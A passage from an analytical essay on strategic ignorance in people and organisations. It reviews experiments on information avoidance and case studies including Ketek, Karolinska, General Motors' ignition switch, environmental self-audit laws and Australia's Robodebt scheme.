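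If those deciders had cared only about how the money was divided, they would have clicked, because the information was free and could have helped them choose. Dana and colleagues concluded that people's apparent preference for fairness was partly an illusion, since people who are fair when they know the facts will use ignorance as an excuse when they can. Spiekermann mentions a more charitable explanation from his own work with Arne Weiss, which is that some people may believe fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. They would then be sincerely following a lenient rule, much like an official who believes that no duty arises until legal advice is final.

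### How often people decline to look

The original groups were small, but the result has held up. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 published studies that used the game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, chose without looking. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies and exceeded a third in 11 of them.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is a larger meta-analysis that includes variations on the game. The team analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when experimenters gave it to them. Two members of the team, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, put the shares of generous choices at 39% and 55% in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose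 Not to Know*, and say that the data came from 22 earlier studies.

Their article also says that 60% of the people who stayed ignorant chose selfishly when interests conflicted, compared with 36% of those who looked. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 39%. With 40% of people staying ignorant, they imply that about 54% chose generously, which would be almost no drop. The 15.6-point drop is the safer figure because the paper's abstract gives it.

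### Excuse, indifference or inattention

People may not click the button because they want an excuse, because they would take the $6 whatever they learned, or because they aren't paying attention. To separate these explanations, Vu and colleagues compared people who chose to look with people who received the information automatically. Those who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous. If people skipped the button at random, the two groups should have behaved alike. Vu and Leib conclude that ignorance is at least partly deliberate, not just the result of confusion, laziness or indifference.

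The comparison is evidence against pure chance, but it does not show that anyone wanted an excuse. In a hypothetical group of 100 people whose interests conflict with the recipient's, 55 would choose B and 45 would choose A if they were told about the conflict.

| | Would choose B if told | Would choose A if told | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Did not look | 18 | 22 | 40 |

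Suppose 40 of 100 people do not look. Of these, 22 are selfish and do not look because the answer would not change their choice. The other 18 are generous but distracted, and they take the $6. Of the 60 who look, 62% are generous, seven points above the 55% in the whole group. Generous choices fall from 55 to 37, close to the observed drop. Indifference and inattention together can therefore produce both main findings without anyone avoiding the truth.

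Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, designed a control in which people have no need to stay ignorant to protect their image. They kept the game the same but paid the decider's earnings to another participant, so the choice affected only two strangers' earnings. A decider who wants to feel fair can then look at the information and choose the fair option without giving up any money, so any avoidance that remains must have another cause.

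Most of the avoidance remained when deciders' own earnings were not at stake. Across three online studies and one with students at the University of Pennsylvania, between 62% and 72% of deciders did not look at the information when their own earnings were at stake, compared with between 41% and 55% when they were choosing for others. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image concerns, which would therefore account for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. Earlier work usually subtracted the share of people who are selfish when informed from the share who do not look. That method would have put the figure above 50% in each of the online studies.

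To look for the other causes, they changed the amounts so that A and B paid the decider the same. Between 44% and 47% still did not look, although they had nothing to gain from ignorance. When deciders also had to say whether they wanted to look before choosing an option, the share fell to 25%. Few deciders were indifferent to other people, since 98% of those who saw the amounts when interests agreed chose the option that was better for both players. Much of the avoidance therefore seems to come from people who had not thought the problem through or did not want to bother. The published version of *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), with 6,421 subjects, also finds that image matters, but less than one might have expected.

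The minority who do protect their image may be protecting it in their own eyes. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models a person who values money and other people's welfare, but also wants to believe that they are good. In the model, people judge their own character by what they have done, as an observer would. Taking the $6 after looking is strong evidence of selfishness, while taking it without looking is weaker evidence because they might have acted well had they known.

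In the invented group, everyone who looked and took the $6 is selfish, but 18 of the 40 people who did not look would have been generous if told, so each of the 40 has a 45% chance of being generous, judging by behaviour alone. People who avoid the truth on purpose can therefore pass as honestly inattentive, and this becomes easier as honest inattention becomes more common. The same is presumably true in busy offices.

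### What makes people look

Deciders stay ignorant more often when ignorance is the default. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% stayed ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant.

Fewer people stay ignorant when they have to choose whether to know, perhaps partly because asking not to know is harder to excuse than failing to ask. But Exley and Kessler found a similar fall, from 45% to 20%, among people choosing between two strangers, so forcing a choice also helps those who were just inattentive. In most organizations ignorance is the default, because no review happens until somebody commissions one. The Robodebt Royal Commission proposed that officials either finalise draft advice or record why they did not. This would change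 the default for one kind of document, whatever the official's motive for leaving it unfinished.

According to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information less when it is cheaper to get and when being fair costs them less. The worked example predicts the same for the costs of testing and repair, but it differs from the experiments on the likelihood of harm. Players are more willing to stay ignorant when their selfish choice probably hurts nobody, presumably because they feel less guilty. In the worked example, an operator with low liability for unknown defects has more reason to avoid a test as harm becomes more likely. As complaints accumulate, a manager may therefore feel more obliged to test while the organization has a stronger legal reason not to.

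People also seek information readily when it places no new demands on them. Grossman and Hua report that players who are uninformed by default readily choose to learn more once ignorance no longer serves as an excuse. Laziness alone can't easily explain this, which supports the view that some of the avoidance is strategic.

Other results are less consistent. Time pressure increases avoidance. Putting the decision to look and the choice of payment on separate screens greatly reduced avoidance in a 2025 experiment, but made almost no difference in Grossman's earlier work. Experimenters have found in pilot studies that small changes in the wording of a question can have large effects. Other experiments produced null results, including some with Norwegian participants, some in donation settings and some using games built on trust. These findings offer little basis for predicting how many people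 would avoid information in a new setting.

### Blame, advisers and agents

*Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) tested whether other people accept ignorance as an excuse by adding an onlooker who saw what the decider did and could impose a penalty. For the same unfair outcome, onlookers punished deciders who had not looked less than those who had looked and gone ahead. When the outcome was not unfair, however, they punished the ignorant deciders more, so failing to look could itself bring punishment. The liabilities in the worked example follow a similar pattern, since an unknown defect costs the operator less than a known one but carries some chance of a finding of wilful blindness.

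Sharing a decision makes it easier to act selfishly, even when nothing is hidden. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version of Dana and colleagues' game, in which a third person received the low payment only if two deciders both chose selfishly. Either decider could have prevented this, but each was much more likely to choose selfishly than a person deciding alone. People in organizations are often in a similar position, where any of several people could have stopped something and each can blame the others.

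Voting is another way to share a decision. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (Momsen and Ohndorf, 2023) compared individual choices with group votes in an experiment about climate protection. In every setting, participants chose selfishly less often when they could see the effects on others from the start. The gap was most noticeable for individual choices and one of the voting arrangements, which suggests that voting neither reliably prevents avoidance nor reliably worsens it.

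A person can also hand the decision to somebody else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants, over many rounds, either divide money with a recipient themselves or hire agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less from the agents, often close to nothing. Participants didn't have to order this, because they could keep hiring agents who gave little. The experiment concerns responsibility more than knowledge, since participants could work out what their agents were doing.

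Several recent experiments add an adviser to the hidden-payoff game, which makes it more like an organization with lawyers or consultants. Grossman and Hua describe one by Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in which advisers who had the relevant information competed for deciders' business. Deciders who preferred not to know sought out advisers who would keep quiet, so having advisers available did little to reduce ignorance or increase generosity.

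Advisers are less accommodating when deciders cannot pick them. In a 2025 experiment by Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele, some third parties went along with a decider's wish not to know, but most passed on or withheld information according to their own preferences. Compared with the results from Soraperra's competitive market experiment, this suggests that advisers' independence depends partly on who hires them. An organization that can choose its reviewer, or return to a law firm that has given it advice it liked, resembles the deciders in that market, while one that has to accept an auditor appointed by somebody else is closer to the deciders in Mol's experiment.

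### Applying the results to organizations

The games show that people avoid knowledge even when they face no threat of liability and have almost nothing at stake. Legal reform that imposed the same liability for unknown defects as for known ones would not remove every reason for avoidance, because some officials would still prefer not to find out that they had harmed people. This motive is also personal, so it can affect an official even when the organization would be better off knowing.

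The rates in these experiments, including the 40% in the meta-analysis, can't be used to predict how often departments will decline a review. In the game, the same person has the suspicion, decides whether to check and keeps the extra dollar, while in a department these may be three different people. The player's check is free, takes a second and gives a certain answer, whereas a legal review can take months and end in a qualified opinion. Players also know the exact odds that their choice will do harm, while officials may disagree about whether the complaints indicate a problem.

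Some features of organizations, such as divided responsibility and the freedom to choose advisers, should increase avoidance. Others should reduce it. A colleague can insist on an answer, auditors can arrive uninvited, and a refusal may leave a record that someone reads years later. Lawyers also have professional duties that a player in a game does not. Superiors could increase or reduce avoidance, depending on whether they reward people for reporting bad news. The experiments test a few of these features one at a time, so they don't show how the features combine.

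The meta-analysis is also limited by its participants, who, as Big Think notes, came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States and made one-off decisions, while the people who run a benefits system face the same question every month. The geographical limit now matters less, since a large 2025 study of many societies by Molho and colleagues found that avoidance is not confined to any one region.

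Even in the laboratory, the results describe groups. Exley and Kessler can estimate how much of the avoidance in their game served to protect people's image, but they cannot tell which players were protecting theirs, because distracted players don't press the button either. An inquiry into a real organization has to make that judgement about named individuals. The experiments make it plausible that an official who left legal advice in draft was avoiding information, but inattention is an equally serious possibility.

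## Field studies of organizations that avoid information

Researchers have studied information avoidance in real organizations in two main ways. Sociologists reconstruct single cases from documents and interviews, which can show how people dismissed a warning but not how common that is. Economists and policy researchers compare many companies under different laws. This can show whether companies look for defects more often when the law protects what they find, but it reveals little about managers' thinking.

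### Ketek and the Food and Drug Administration

*The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) examines the best-known case, the licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure. When the US Food and Drug Administration first reviewed the drug in 2001, it noticed symptoms of liver damage in trial patients and asked for another trial. The manufacturer enrolled 24,000 patients in only five months and reported that Ketek was as safe as the alternatives, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*.

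One of the doctors running the trial of the drug Ketek had committed fraud, for which she later went to prison. The FDA knew of serious problems with the trial's data when its outside advisers met in January 2003 to consider the drug, but it did not tell them. Some advisers later said that knowing about the problems might have changed what they did. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, and its commissioner later testified that the agency had not used the flawed trial in that decision.

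Current and former FDA employees alleged that the agency relied on reports of side effects from countries where the drug Ketek was already on sale. The Pump Handle (2006), a public health blog, describes a letter in which David Graham, an FDA drug safety officer, objected that the foreign data could not have revealed the problem. The FDA had treated the lack of warning signs in the foreign reports as confirmation that the drug was safe.

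Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 100,000, a million people have taken it, and doctors report one case in ten. There will be about ten cases, and a regulator should expect one report. It has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of receiving none, so an absence of reports would be poor evidence that the drug is safe.

What the manufacturer knew is still disputed. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reports that the FDA criticized the company in 2007 for failing to secure the fraudulent doctor's compliance promptly, and that a spokesman replied that the company had run the trial in good faith. Congress held a hearing on the question the next year, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*. According to *catastrophic failure more on ketek* (2008), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, one FDA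 agent said that his request to examine what the company knew had been blocked.

McGoey argues that doctors, regulators and manufacturers involved in drug regulation often compete to claim they knew the least. Ignorance helps them deny liability after a disaster, and can also help them command resources and present themselves as experts when outcomes are unpredictable.

This strategic view implies that people who avoid knowledge already have some of it, because they must know roughly where a problem lies to avoid looking there. An agency that checks everything except the one suspect trial probably has some idea of what it would find. The working test therefore begins with grounds for suspicion.

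The Ketek case is stronger evidence that ignorance is useful afterwards than that anyone sought it beforehand. Both a manufacturer that was deceived and one that deliberately avoided asking would say they had not known. The FDA's silence towards its advisers also fits concealment better than avoidance, because the agency already knew about the problems.

### Ignorance without a directing elite

Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, object to treating an organization as one actor whose leaders decide what it should not know. In their account, ordinary employees do much of the avoiding, often without a clear plan. The paper is conceptual and draws on earlier research and the researchers' own experience of organizations, not on new data.

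How strongly people want to avoid knowing something is separate from how hard it is to find out. A junior trader selling complex mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis might have had little wish to stay ignorant but great difficulty understanding the product. A senior partner in the same firm could have understood it easily but had more reason not to try. To an outsider, both would seem to have simply failed to ask, but training might help the trader and would do nothing for the partner.

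The causes they list include professional norms, the division of labour, restricted access to information and the wish to think well of oneself. Subordinates can also assume that somebody senior is dealing with the matter. Any of these causes can stop an inquiry without an order from above, and they can change quickly. In an earlier study they cite, a new school principal began visiting classrooms to see whether teachers were meeting their obligations, which her predecessor had not done although it was easy.

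Alvesson and colleagues' main illustration is Google. Tristan Harris, a design ethicist there, sent 15 to 20 colleagues a presentation arguing that the company had a moral responsibility for how its products captured people's attention. By his account, about 400 people were soon viewing it at once, colleagues across the company wrote to agree, and co-founder Larry Page heard about it in three meetings that day. Nothing happened afterward, and Alvesson and colleagues suggest that employees took senior leaders' silence as a sign that the subject was unwelcome. On their account, people who had wanted to address it became defensive and avoided it, probably because they were anxious about going further than seemed authorized.

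They call this reading somewhat speculative and deliberately leave out formal power and the profit motive, the first two things a strategic explanation would examine. They also exclude fraud and cases where somebody clearly uses ignorance to protect themselves. The paper therefore makes a good case that unplanned avoidance exists, but it cannot show that planned avoidance is rare.

### Five years of warnings at Karolinska

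*Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) provides much more evidence, from a single case. In 2010 the Karolinska Institute, a leading Swedish medical university, and its adjoining hospital recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon famous for replacing patients' windpipes with plastic tubes. The tubes failed to integrate with the surrounding tissue, and his patients suffered severe complications. Karolinska fired him in 2016, and a Swedish appeal court convicted him of gross assault in 2023.

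The researchers wanted to know how managers had kept dismissing increasingly serious warnings for five years. They collected 5,793 pages of documents, interviewed 17 people, some more than once, and obtained 44 recordings of witness hearings.

The first warnings about Macchiarini were informal and came during his recruitment, when four of his five referees praised his technique but questioned his moral judgement and appetite for risk. The recruiters sought more information from an Italian politician known to admire him. When four employees later raised concerns about his patients, managers, who saw Macchiarini as a genius, treated them as timid. In 2013 two of the four went to two senior professors, who told them that the matter was too advanced to understand.

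From 2014 the critics made formal accusations, including a 400-page report, and managers could no longer dismiss them, so they divided the problem up. The head of the institute asked an ethics committee about one set of allegations, and when the committee classified them as questions of "philosophy of science", he treated the matter as settled. In 2015, after press coverage, he commissioned an external review, which ran to about 1,500 pages and found Macchiarini guilty of research misconduct. The institute cleared Macchiarini anyway, arguing that his patients had no better treatment available.

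Essén and Alvesson call this "ambiguity-juggling". Managers presented some uncertain things as obvious, such as the surgeon's brilliance or the limits of their own responsibility, and some knowable things as beyond anyone's understanding. They could point to questions they had asked, so they did not seem to be avoiding anything. One employee recalled an effort to learn just enough to dismiss the warnings. At first managers wanted to protect a possible breakthrough, but later they feared having to admit how long they had neglected a real danger. Similarly, in the worked example, the cost of fixing a defect rises with every year of delay.

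By the working test, Karolinska seems to have first avoided information, by turning to a known admirer and declining to judge the complications. It then disregarded information by clearing the surgeon after the external review had given it an answer.

Essén and Alvesson found no coordinated strategy. Managers said they struggled with a situation they did not know how to handle, but they also shared an unwillingness to investigate, largely to protect the breakthrough and reputations, including their own. The researchers conclude that the ignoring was "both reactive and strategic". They report that several of their sources contradicted the explanation that managers had simply lacked time or failed to understand.

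Essén and Alvesson began their interviews assuming that the lack of response took effort, which may have led them to see effort where there was none. Most of the accounts are retrospective, and witnesses at the hearings had good reason to appear innocent. Emails and public statements from the time support the description of what managers told each other, but there is much less evidence of what they privately believed. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully capture this private reasoning.

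### Strategy or by-product of routine

Knudsen, Pors and Bakken (2023), in *Organised ignorance*, go further than Alvesson and colleagues by proposing that ignorance can emerge from the way an organization works, without anyone intending it. In one Danish project they describe, the managers in charge of an algorithm for advising caseworkers did not know how it worked. They relied instead on hopes that it would produce motivated jobseekers and gifted caseworkers. The researchers who studied the project did not treat this ignorance as strategic.

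Kronblad, Essén and Mähring (2024) studied what looks like a more purposeful case, a Swedish municipality that used an algorithm to assign children to schools. According to Essén and Alvesson's summary, the municipality avoided and obstructed information about the harm this caused, so parents could not scrutinize the system. Since automated systems can produce either pattern, the fact that managers did not understand their software is weak evidence of why they didn't.

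The two views make different predictions. If ignorance is a by-product of routine, it should affect welcome and unwelcome information about equally and continue even when nothing is at stake. If it is strategic, people should finish the reports that favour them, neglect the others, and become more curious when an answer is no longer dangerous. They may also make an effort to stay ignorant, such as by moving a discussion to the telephone. Sometimes they state the strategy openly. *Organised ignorance* describes activists in France's yellow vest movement whose motto was that you can't report or leak information you don't know.

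Suppose an investigator, before looking at how an agency handled a damaging piece of legal advice, puts the chance that its officials were avoiding the answer at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then finds that the advice never got past a draft. Suppose also that officials who were avoiding the answer would leave such advice unfinished 90% of the time.

| Share of harmless advice the agency leaves in draft | How much likelier an unfinished draft is under avoidance | Revised chance of avoidance |
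|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 times | 43% |
| 3% | 30 times | 88% |

An unfinished draft is much weaker evidence that an agency deliberately avoided information if the agency often leaves paperwork unfinished. To find out whether it does, investigators would need to examine a sample of its uncontroversial files, which inquiries are seldom set up to do.

Even good data of this kind might not settle the argument, because a routine can begin innocently and survive because it is convenient. An agency might first accept draft advice to save money and later notice that drafts are easier to ignore. Officials who kept the practice for that reason would be making a choice, even if nobody had designed the practice for that purpose. The working test is only whether people with grounds for suspicion made such a choice. They could have done so without a plan from the top, so Alvesson and colleagues' objection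 to the idea of a directing elite does not excuse the individuals involved.

### Laws that protect environmental self-audits

Researchers can't randomly assign real organizations a reason to avoid information, but American environmental law provides a fairly close substitute. Companies that audit their own compliance may find violations that regulators can punish. Oregon passed the first law to address this in 1993, and about half the states eventually adopted some form of protection. These protections include privileges, which keep audit reports out of evidence, and immunities, which waive or reduce penalties for violations that companies disclose promptly and correct. Arlen had proposed protections of this general kind because monitoring can increase a company's expected fines.

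Immunity and privilege should affect companies differently. In the worked example, an operator that did not test faced an average cost of 9. Suppose repair costs 20 and a discovered defect also brings a fine of 15 for past violations. Testing then costs 1 + 0.3 × 35, or 11.5, on average, so the operator doesn't test. An immunity that removes the fine lowers that cost to 7, and the operator tests and repairs. A privilege leaves the fine in place if the violation comes to light some other way. It also makes the company's knowledge harder to prove, which makes it cheaper for the company to find a defect and leave it unrepaired.

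The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed the state laws and adopted its own policy in 1995. If a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it and fixes it, the agency waives the punitive part of the penalty but can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. To support the policy, the agency cited a Price Waterhouse survey in which more than half of responding companies said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. The survey measured only stated intentions, and the companies had an interest in lower penalties.

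In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures compared manufacturing facilities in states with and without audit-protection laws and reported little difference in how much they audited. This suggests that the laws had at most a modest effect, although states that passed them may have differed in other ways. No settled figure exists for how much extra auditing the laws produced.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the federal policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results are in the direction the worked example predicts, because enforcement makes an unknown defect worse for the company and immunity makes a known one less harmful to it.

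Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies reported under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies with serious problems may not have looked for them, or may have found them and not reported them.

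Regulators see disclosures but not private audits, so the available data cannot show whether a law led factories to look for more violations or to report more of those they found. For example, 40 of 100 factories might audit themselves, 20 might find violations, and 5 might report them. If a new law raises the number of reports to 10, the additional reports may come from factories that had already found violations. In that case, the law would have reduced concealment but not avoidance.

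### General Motors and the ignition switch

The General Motors (GM) case shows in detail how a company can fail to put together what its employees know. In 2014 it recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His 2014 report drew on more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents.

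GM approved the ignition switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than the specification allowed. By 2005 engineers knew that cars were stalling, but they classified this as an inconvenience to customers, not a safety problem. Those handling the complaints did not realize that the airbags would not deploy if the switch slipped out of the run position. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in 2007 after investigating a fatal crash. GM had a copy of his report in its files, but its own investigators took years longer to make the same connection. GM's mistakes in this early period look mostly honest, made worse because knowledge was scattered across departments.

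The problem went from committee to committee. Valukas could seldom identify anyone who had made a decision, and employees described a gesture they called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Committees like these can fail to act on a warning without ever rejecting it. Each member can reasonably believe that someone is handling the matter, and the committee leaves no written refusal for investigators to find.

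Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. A 2008 company presentation had advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. As a result, GM's formal records contained less than its employees knew. However, an engineer who took no notes because he believed this was company policy may not have suspected anything about the ignition switch, so his missing notes are better evidence about GM's culture than about him.

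While defending lawsuits over crashes, GM's lawyers noticed a pattern of airbags failing to deploy, and in 2011 they pressed for an engineering investigation. But they also helped limit knowledge of the problem by settling claims confidentially, and the general counsel did not learn of it until February 2014. The Post Office's lawyers were also intermediaries between technical findings and the people who needed them.

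GM's investigation that began in 2011 stalled partly because newer cars did not have the fault and nobody could explain why. In 2006 an engineer had approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number, and he later denied knowing of any change. An expert working for a dead driver's family discovered the difference by taking switches apart. GM could have done the same much earlier, but not doing so counts as avoidance only if somebody suspected that the switches differed.

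Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described the findings as a pattern of incompetence and neglect and said that Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts. Federal prosecutors, however, accused GM of concealment in the final stage. In a 2015 agreement, GM paid $900 million and admitted that it had not told its regulator about the defect, although some of its staff had understood the danger since about the spring of 2012. Outsiders cannot fully check Valukas's account of the earlier years because a federal judge ruled in 2015 that the records of his interviews were privileged.

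### The cases that never surface

Researchers could study GM and Karolinska because avoidance failed there and courts, reporters or investigators obtained the records. McGoey remarks that the most successful strategic ignorance goes undetected. Cases with candid emails and written refusals are the easiest to expose, so the published record probably overrepresents clumsy avoidance and may make organizations seem more likely to get caught than they are.

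*How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, a methodological note based on research into whistleblowing, argues that scholars who arrive after exposure are studying a revealed secret rather than ignorance that is still being maintained. People who are suppressing knowledge are unlikely to discuss it with a researcher. In the note's own fieldwork, a participant read a draft paper describing their conduct, withdrew consent and threatened to sue if it appeared, so the case was never published in that form.

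Selecting failures for study also biases the research in the opposite direction, by making warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose 1,000 organizations each receive a warning, 100 of the warnings are correct, and managers dismiss 60% of them whether or not they are correct. Researchers will study the 60 organizations that suffered a disaster after ignoring a correct warning, but not the 540 that dismissed a false alarm. Someone who reads only the 60 cases might conclude that the managers should have known, even though their warnings may have looked no different from the 540 false alarms.

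Researchers can reduce both distortions by choosing which cases to study before they know the outcomes. They could take every legal opinion an agency requested in a given year and record which ones it never finished, or follow every formal warning a hospital received. The environmental studies come closer because they include companies that never had a scandal, but they cover only the violations that somebody found and reported.

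## Robodebt: draft advice, an unsought review and an undelivered report

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran the scheme, while Social Services handled benefits policy and the legislation. In 2014 Social Services obtained legal advice that calculating benefit from averaged income might not be consistent with the law. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, based on a proposal that left out both the averaging and the legal problem. The question was not resolved until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method were unlawful.

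In between, officials had several chances to settle the question, or at least to put the scheme's faults on record. Two inquiries later examined what they did. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), then investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to the NACC, which published her findings in March 2026. Her report also quotes Holmes's findings on the six, from a sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report.

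### The legal review that Human Services did not commission

By the end of 2016, critics were attacking the scheme in the press, and some suggested that averaging was unlawful. Barry Jackson, who was running Human Services while its secretary, Kathryn Campbell, was on leave, asked for advice on the scheme's legal basis. Three of the department's lawyers worked on the advice in turn between 6 and 13 January 2017.

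On 10 January one of them, Mark Gladman, wrote a draft that recommended getting advice from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice. Colleagues drafted the instructions. Lisa Carmody, the acting head of the legal division, contacted a suitable lawyer there, Leo Hardiman, who said he had time to do the work. But she had also told Gladman that they first needed to make sure the part of the department running the scheme wanted legal advice.

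The next day the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, formally notified Campbell of an investigation into the scheme. On 13 January Carmody circulated a note based on Gladman's draft. She had stated the arguments for averaging with more certainty and left out the recommendation to seek outside advice. She wrote in her covering email that events had to some extent overtaken the work.

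Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, came back from leave on 16 January and received Carmody's note. She asked Maris Stipnieks, who headed the relevant legal branch, what advice the department already had. He said it had plenty on particular aspects of the scheme but none on whether the process as a whole was legal.

On Saturday 21 January *The Guardian* reported that a class action was possible. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, emailed Musolino and another senior executive, Jonathan Hutson, warning that the minister and perhaps the prime minister would have questions. She doubted they needed outside advice yet and wanted to be "ready with something but not scare the horses". That evening Hutson asked whether any part of the scheme needed the reassurance of the Government Solicitor's view. Musolino replied at 9:04 pm that nobody had advised on the end-to-end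 process and that they could consider getting such advice. Three minutes later Golightly wrote that she wanted to discuss the pros and cons on Monday.

On Monday morning Musolino sent Hutson seven questions for a legal review, including "Is it lawful to 'average' absent any other income information?" She recommended the review if the department wanted assurance on the legal issues. Neither she nor Hutson could later remember a meeting with Golightly about it. Kilgour concluded that Golightly decided against the review on or around that day, and the idea lapsed.

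Golightly died before either inquiry began, so nobody could ask her why. Musolino guessed that Golightly had already assured the minister that the scheme was sound, and that the minister would see a legal review as a sign of doubt. If so, she feared how asking for a review would look, whatever the review found. The worked example left out this risk, which can lead an official to refuse a check even when she expects it to go well.

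This episode comes closest of any in Robodebt to meeting the working test for strategic ignorance. Golightly had grounds for suspicion, because critics had identified a specific legal fault and her chief counsel had told her that nobody had checked the whole process. An outside lawyer was available, but she turned the review down. An adverse opinion would have put pressure on the department to stop the scheme and refund the money. The evidence is weakest on her state of mind. In the same email she wrote that they were not concerned, and Kilgour suspected that she may have honestly believed averaging was lawful. Compliance officers had long used it as a last resort when they could not find better evidence of someone's income, and some of Golightly's staff saw no difference in principle between that practice and the automated version.

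Musolino does not meet the test, because she recommended the inquiry, but she did not press the point. She told Kilgour that she would have pushed harder if she had believed there was a "real problem", but that at that stage she did not know whether there was one, something she would have learned from the review. She also said she would not have been "brave enough to confront Malisa directly".

Carmody said in evidence that the legal division did not seek outside advice unless a business area had asked for it. In her view, Jackson's request did not count because he had wanted a paper explaining the scheme's legal basis, not an opinion on whether it was lawful. The rule probably existed to control spending, but it let the people who ran the scheme decide whether to have it checked.

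### The report that PwC did not deliver

Campbell called the consulting firm PwC on 31 January 2017 about reviewing the scheme's operational problems. She wanted the firm to find faults and fix them quickly. Human Services agreed to pay $853,859 before tax, half after PwC mapped the existing process and half when it completed an implementation plan. The contract required a report at the end.

The review was never likely to settle the legal question. PwC's proposed framework covered the legal basis of the department's rules, but according to Kilgour the work did not include examining whether averaging produced accurate debts. While negotiating the proposal, Human Services also had PwC remove references to debt. Shane West, a PwC partner, gave an innocent explanation, saying the firm was supposed to look at how officials checked discrepancies, not at debt collection.

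Golightly supervised the work closely. In April, when PwC was preparing slides for the minister's office, she sent pages of suggested changes. Late on 17 April she asked the firm to state clearly that the online approach was sound, if that was its view, because the media had been questioning it. Terry Weber, the PwC partner in charge, agreed 13 minutes later. By the end of the month West was asking Weber how far they were "selling the message of Malisa in particular" rather than presenting their own analysis.

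PwC presented its slides to Campbell and the minister's chief of staff on 19 April, and to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May. By 30 May it had also written drafts of the report. One draft, which was 106 pages long, concluded that the scheme's overall intent was sound but that the department needed to redesign its implementation and revise the savings it expected. West had begun calling the document the "non-report" because either Golightly or Jason McNamara, the manager who dealt with PwC, had told the firm to call it an implementation strategy.

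PwC had planned to deliver its final report around 2 June. Instead, Human Services asked for the final invoice on 5 June. The department paid the remaining $469,622, including tax, but never received the report. Neither the department nor PwC has any written record of why. On 16 June, an official in the department's corporate division emailed McNamara to ask whether PwC had submitted a report. McNamara told Kilgour that the division was making mischief, because it knew Golightly feared leaks and would not have shared a copy even if she had one.

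Holmes concluded that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver the report because its details would damage the department's reputation and her own. In the sealed chapter, Holmes wrote that Campbell also aimed to keep the Ombudsman from discovering that the scheme was unlawful. That motive is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the Ombudsman had already reported in April. It also fits poorly with the criticisms Holmes identified in the draft, which were about savings, inaccurate debts and the scheme's general failure, not the law.

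Kilgour agreed that someone senior had stopped the report but thought it was more likely to have been Golightly, acting without Campbell. Golightly had run the contract day to day, had authority over it, and had tried to influence what PwC said. Campbell had brought the firm in and let it explain the failures to the minister, and she denied on oath that she had stopped the report. The evidence against Campbell was weak. One PwC employee remembered hearing from a colleague that Weber had spoken to Campbell and that a report was not required. Weber accepted that the conversation could have happened but could not recall it, and told Kilgour he would have remembered it.

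The inquiries also disagreed about how much the department missed by not taking the report. Holmes thought the report was far more critical than the slides. McNamara, who had received a paper copy of an earlier draft on 4 May, said that the report had more words but was no harsher. Kilgour accepted that account and concluded that the department feared the report would be leaked or requested under freedom of information law. In Kilgour's view, the department worried less about the slides because they were attached to a Cabinet submission and so were likely to stay confidential.

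If Kilgour is right, this was mainly concealment. The minister and the secretary had heard the findings, and the department avoided holding them in a form that the public might obtain. If Holmes is right about the difference between the two documents, the department also turned down detailed criticism it had paid for, which would count as strategic ignorance. Either way, the missing report affected what outsiders could later prove.

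### The Clayton Utz draft

Campbell's successor at Human Services, Renee Leon, asked Musolino in May 2018 whether the department was confident the scheme was lawful, and Musolino said it was. When Leon pressed her for the basis, she cited a principle that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time. Holmes found that there was no such principle and that Musolino knew it. Kilgour did not find that Musolino had acted corruptly.

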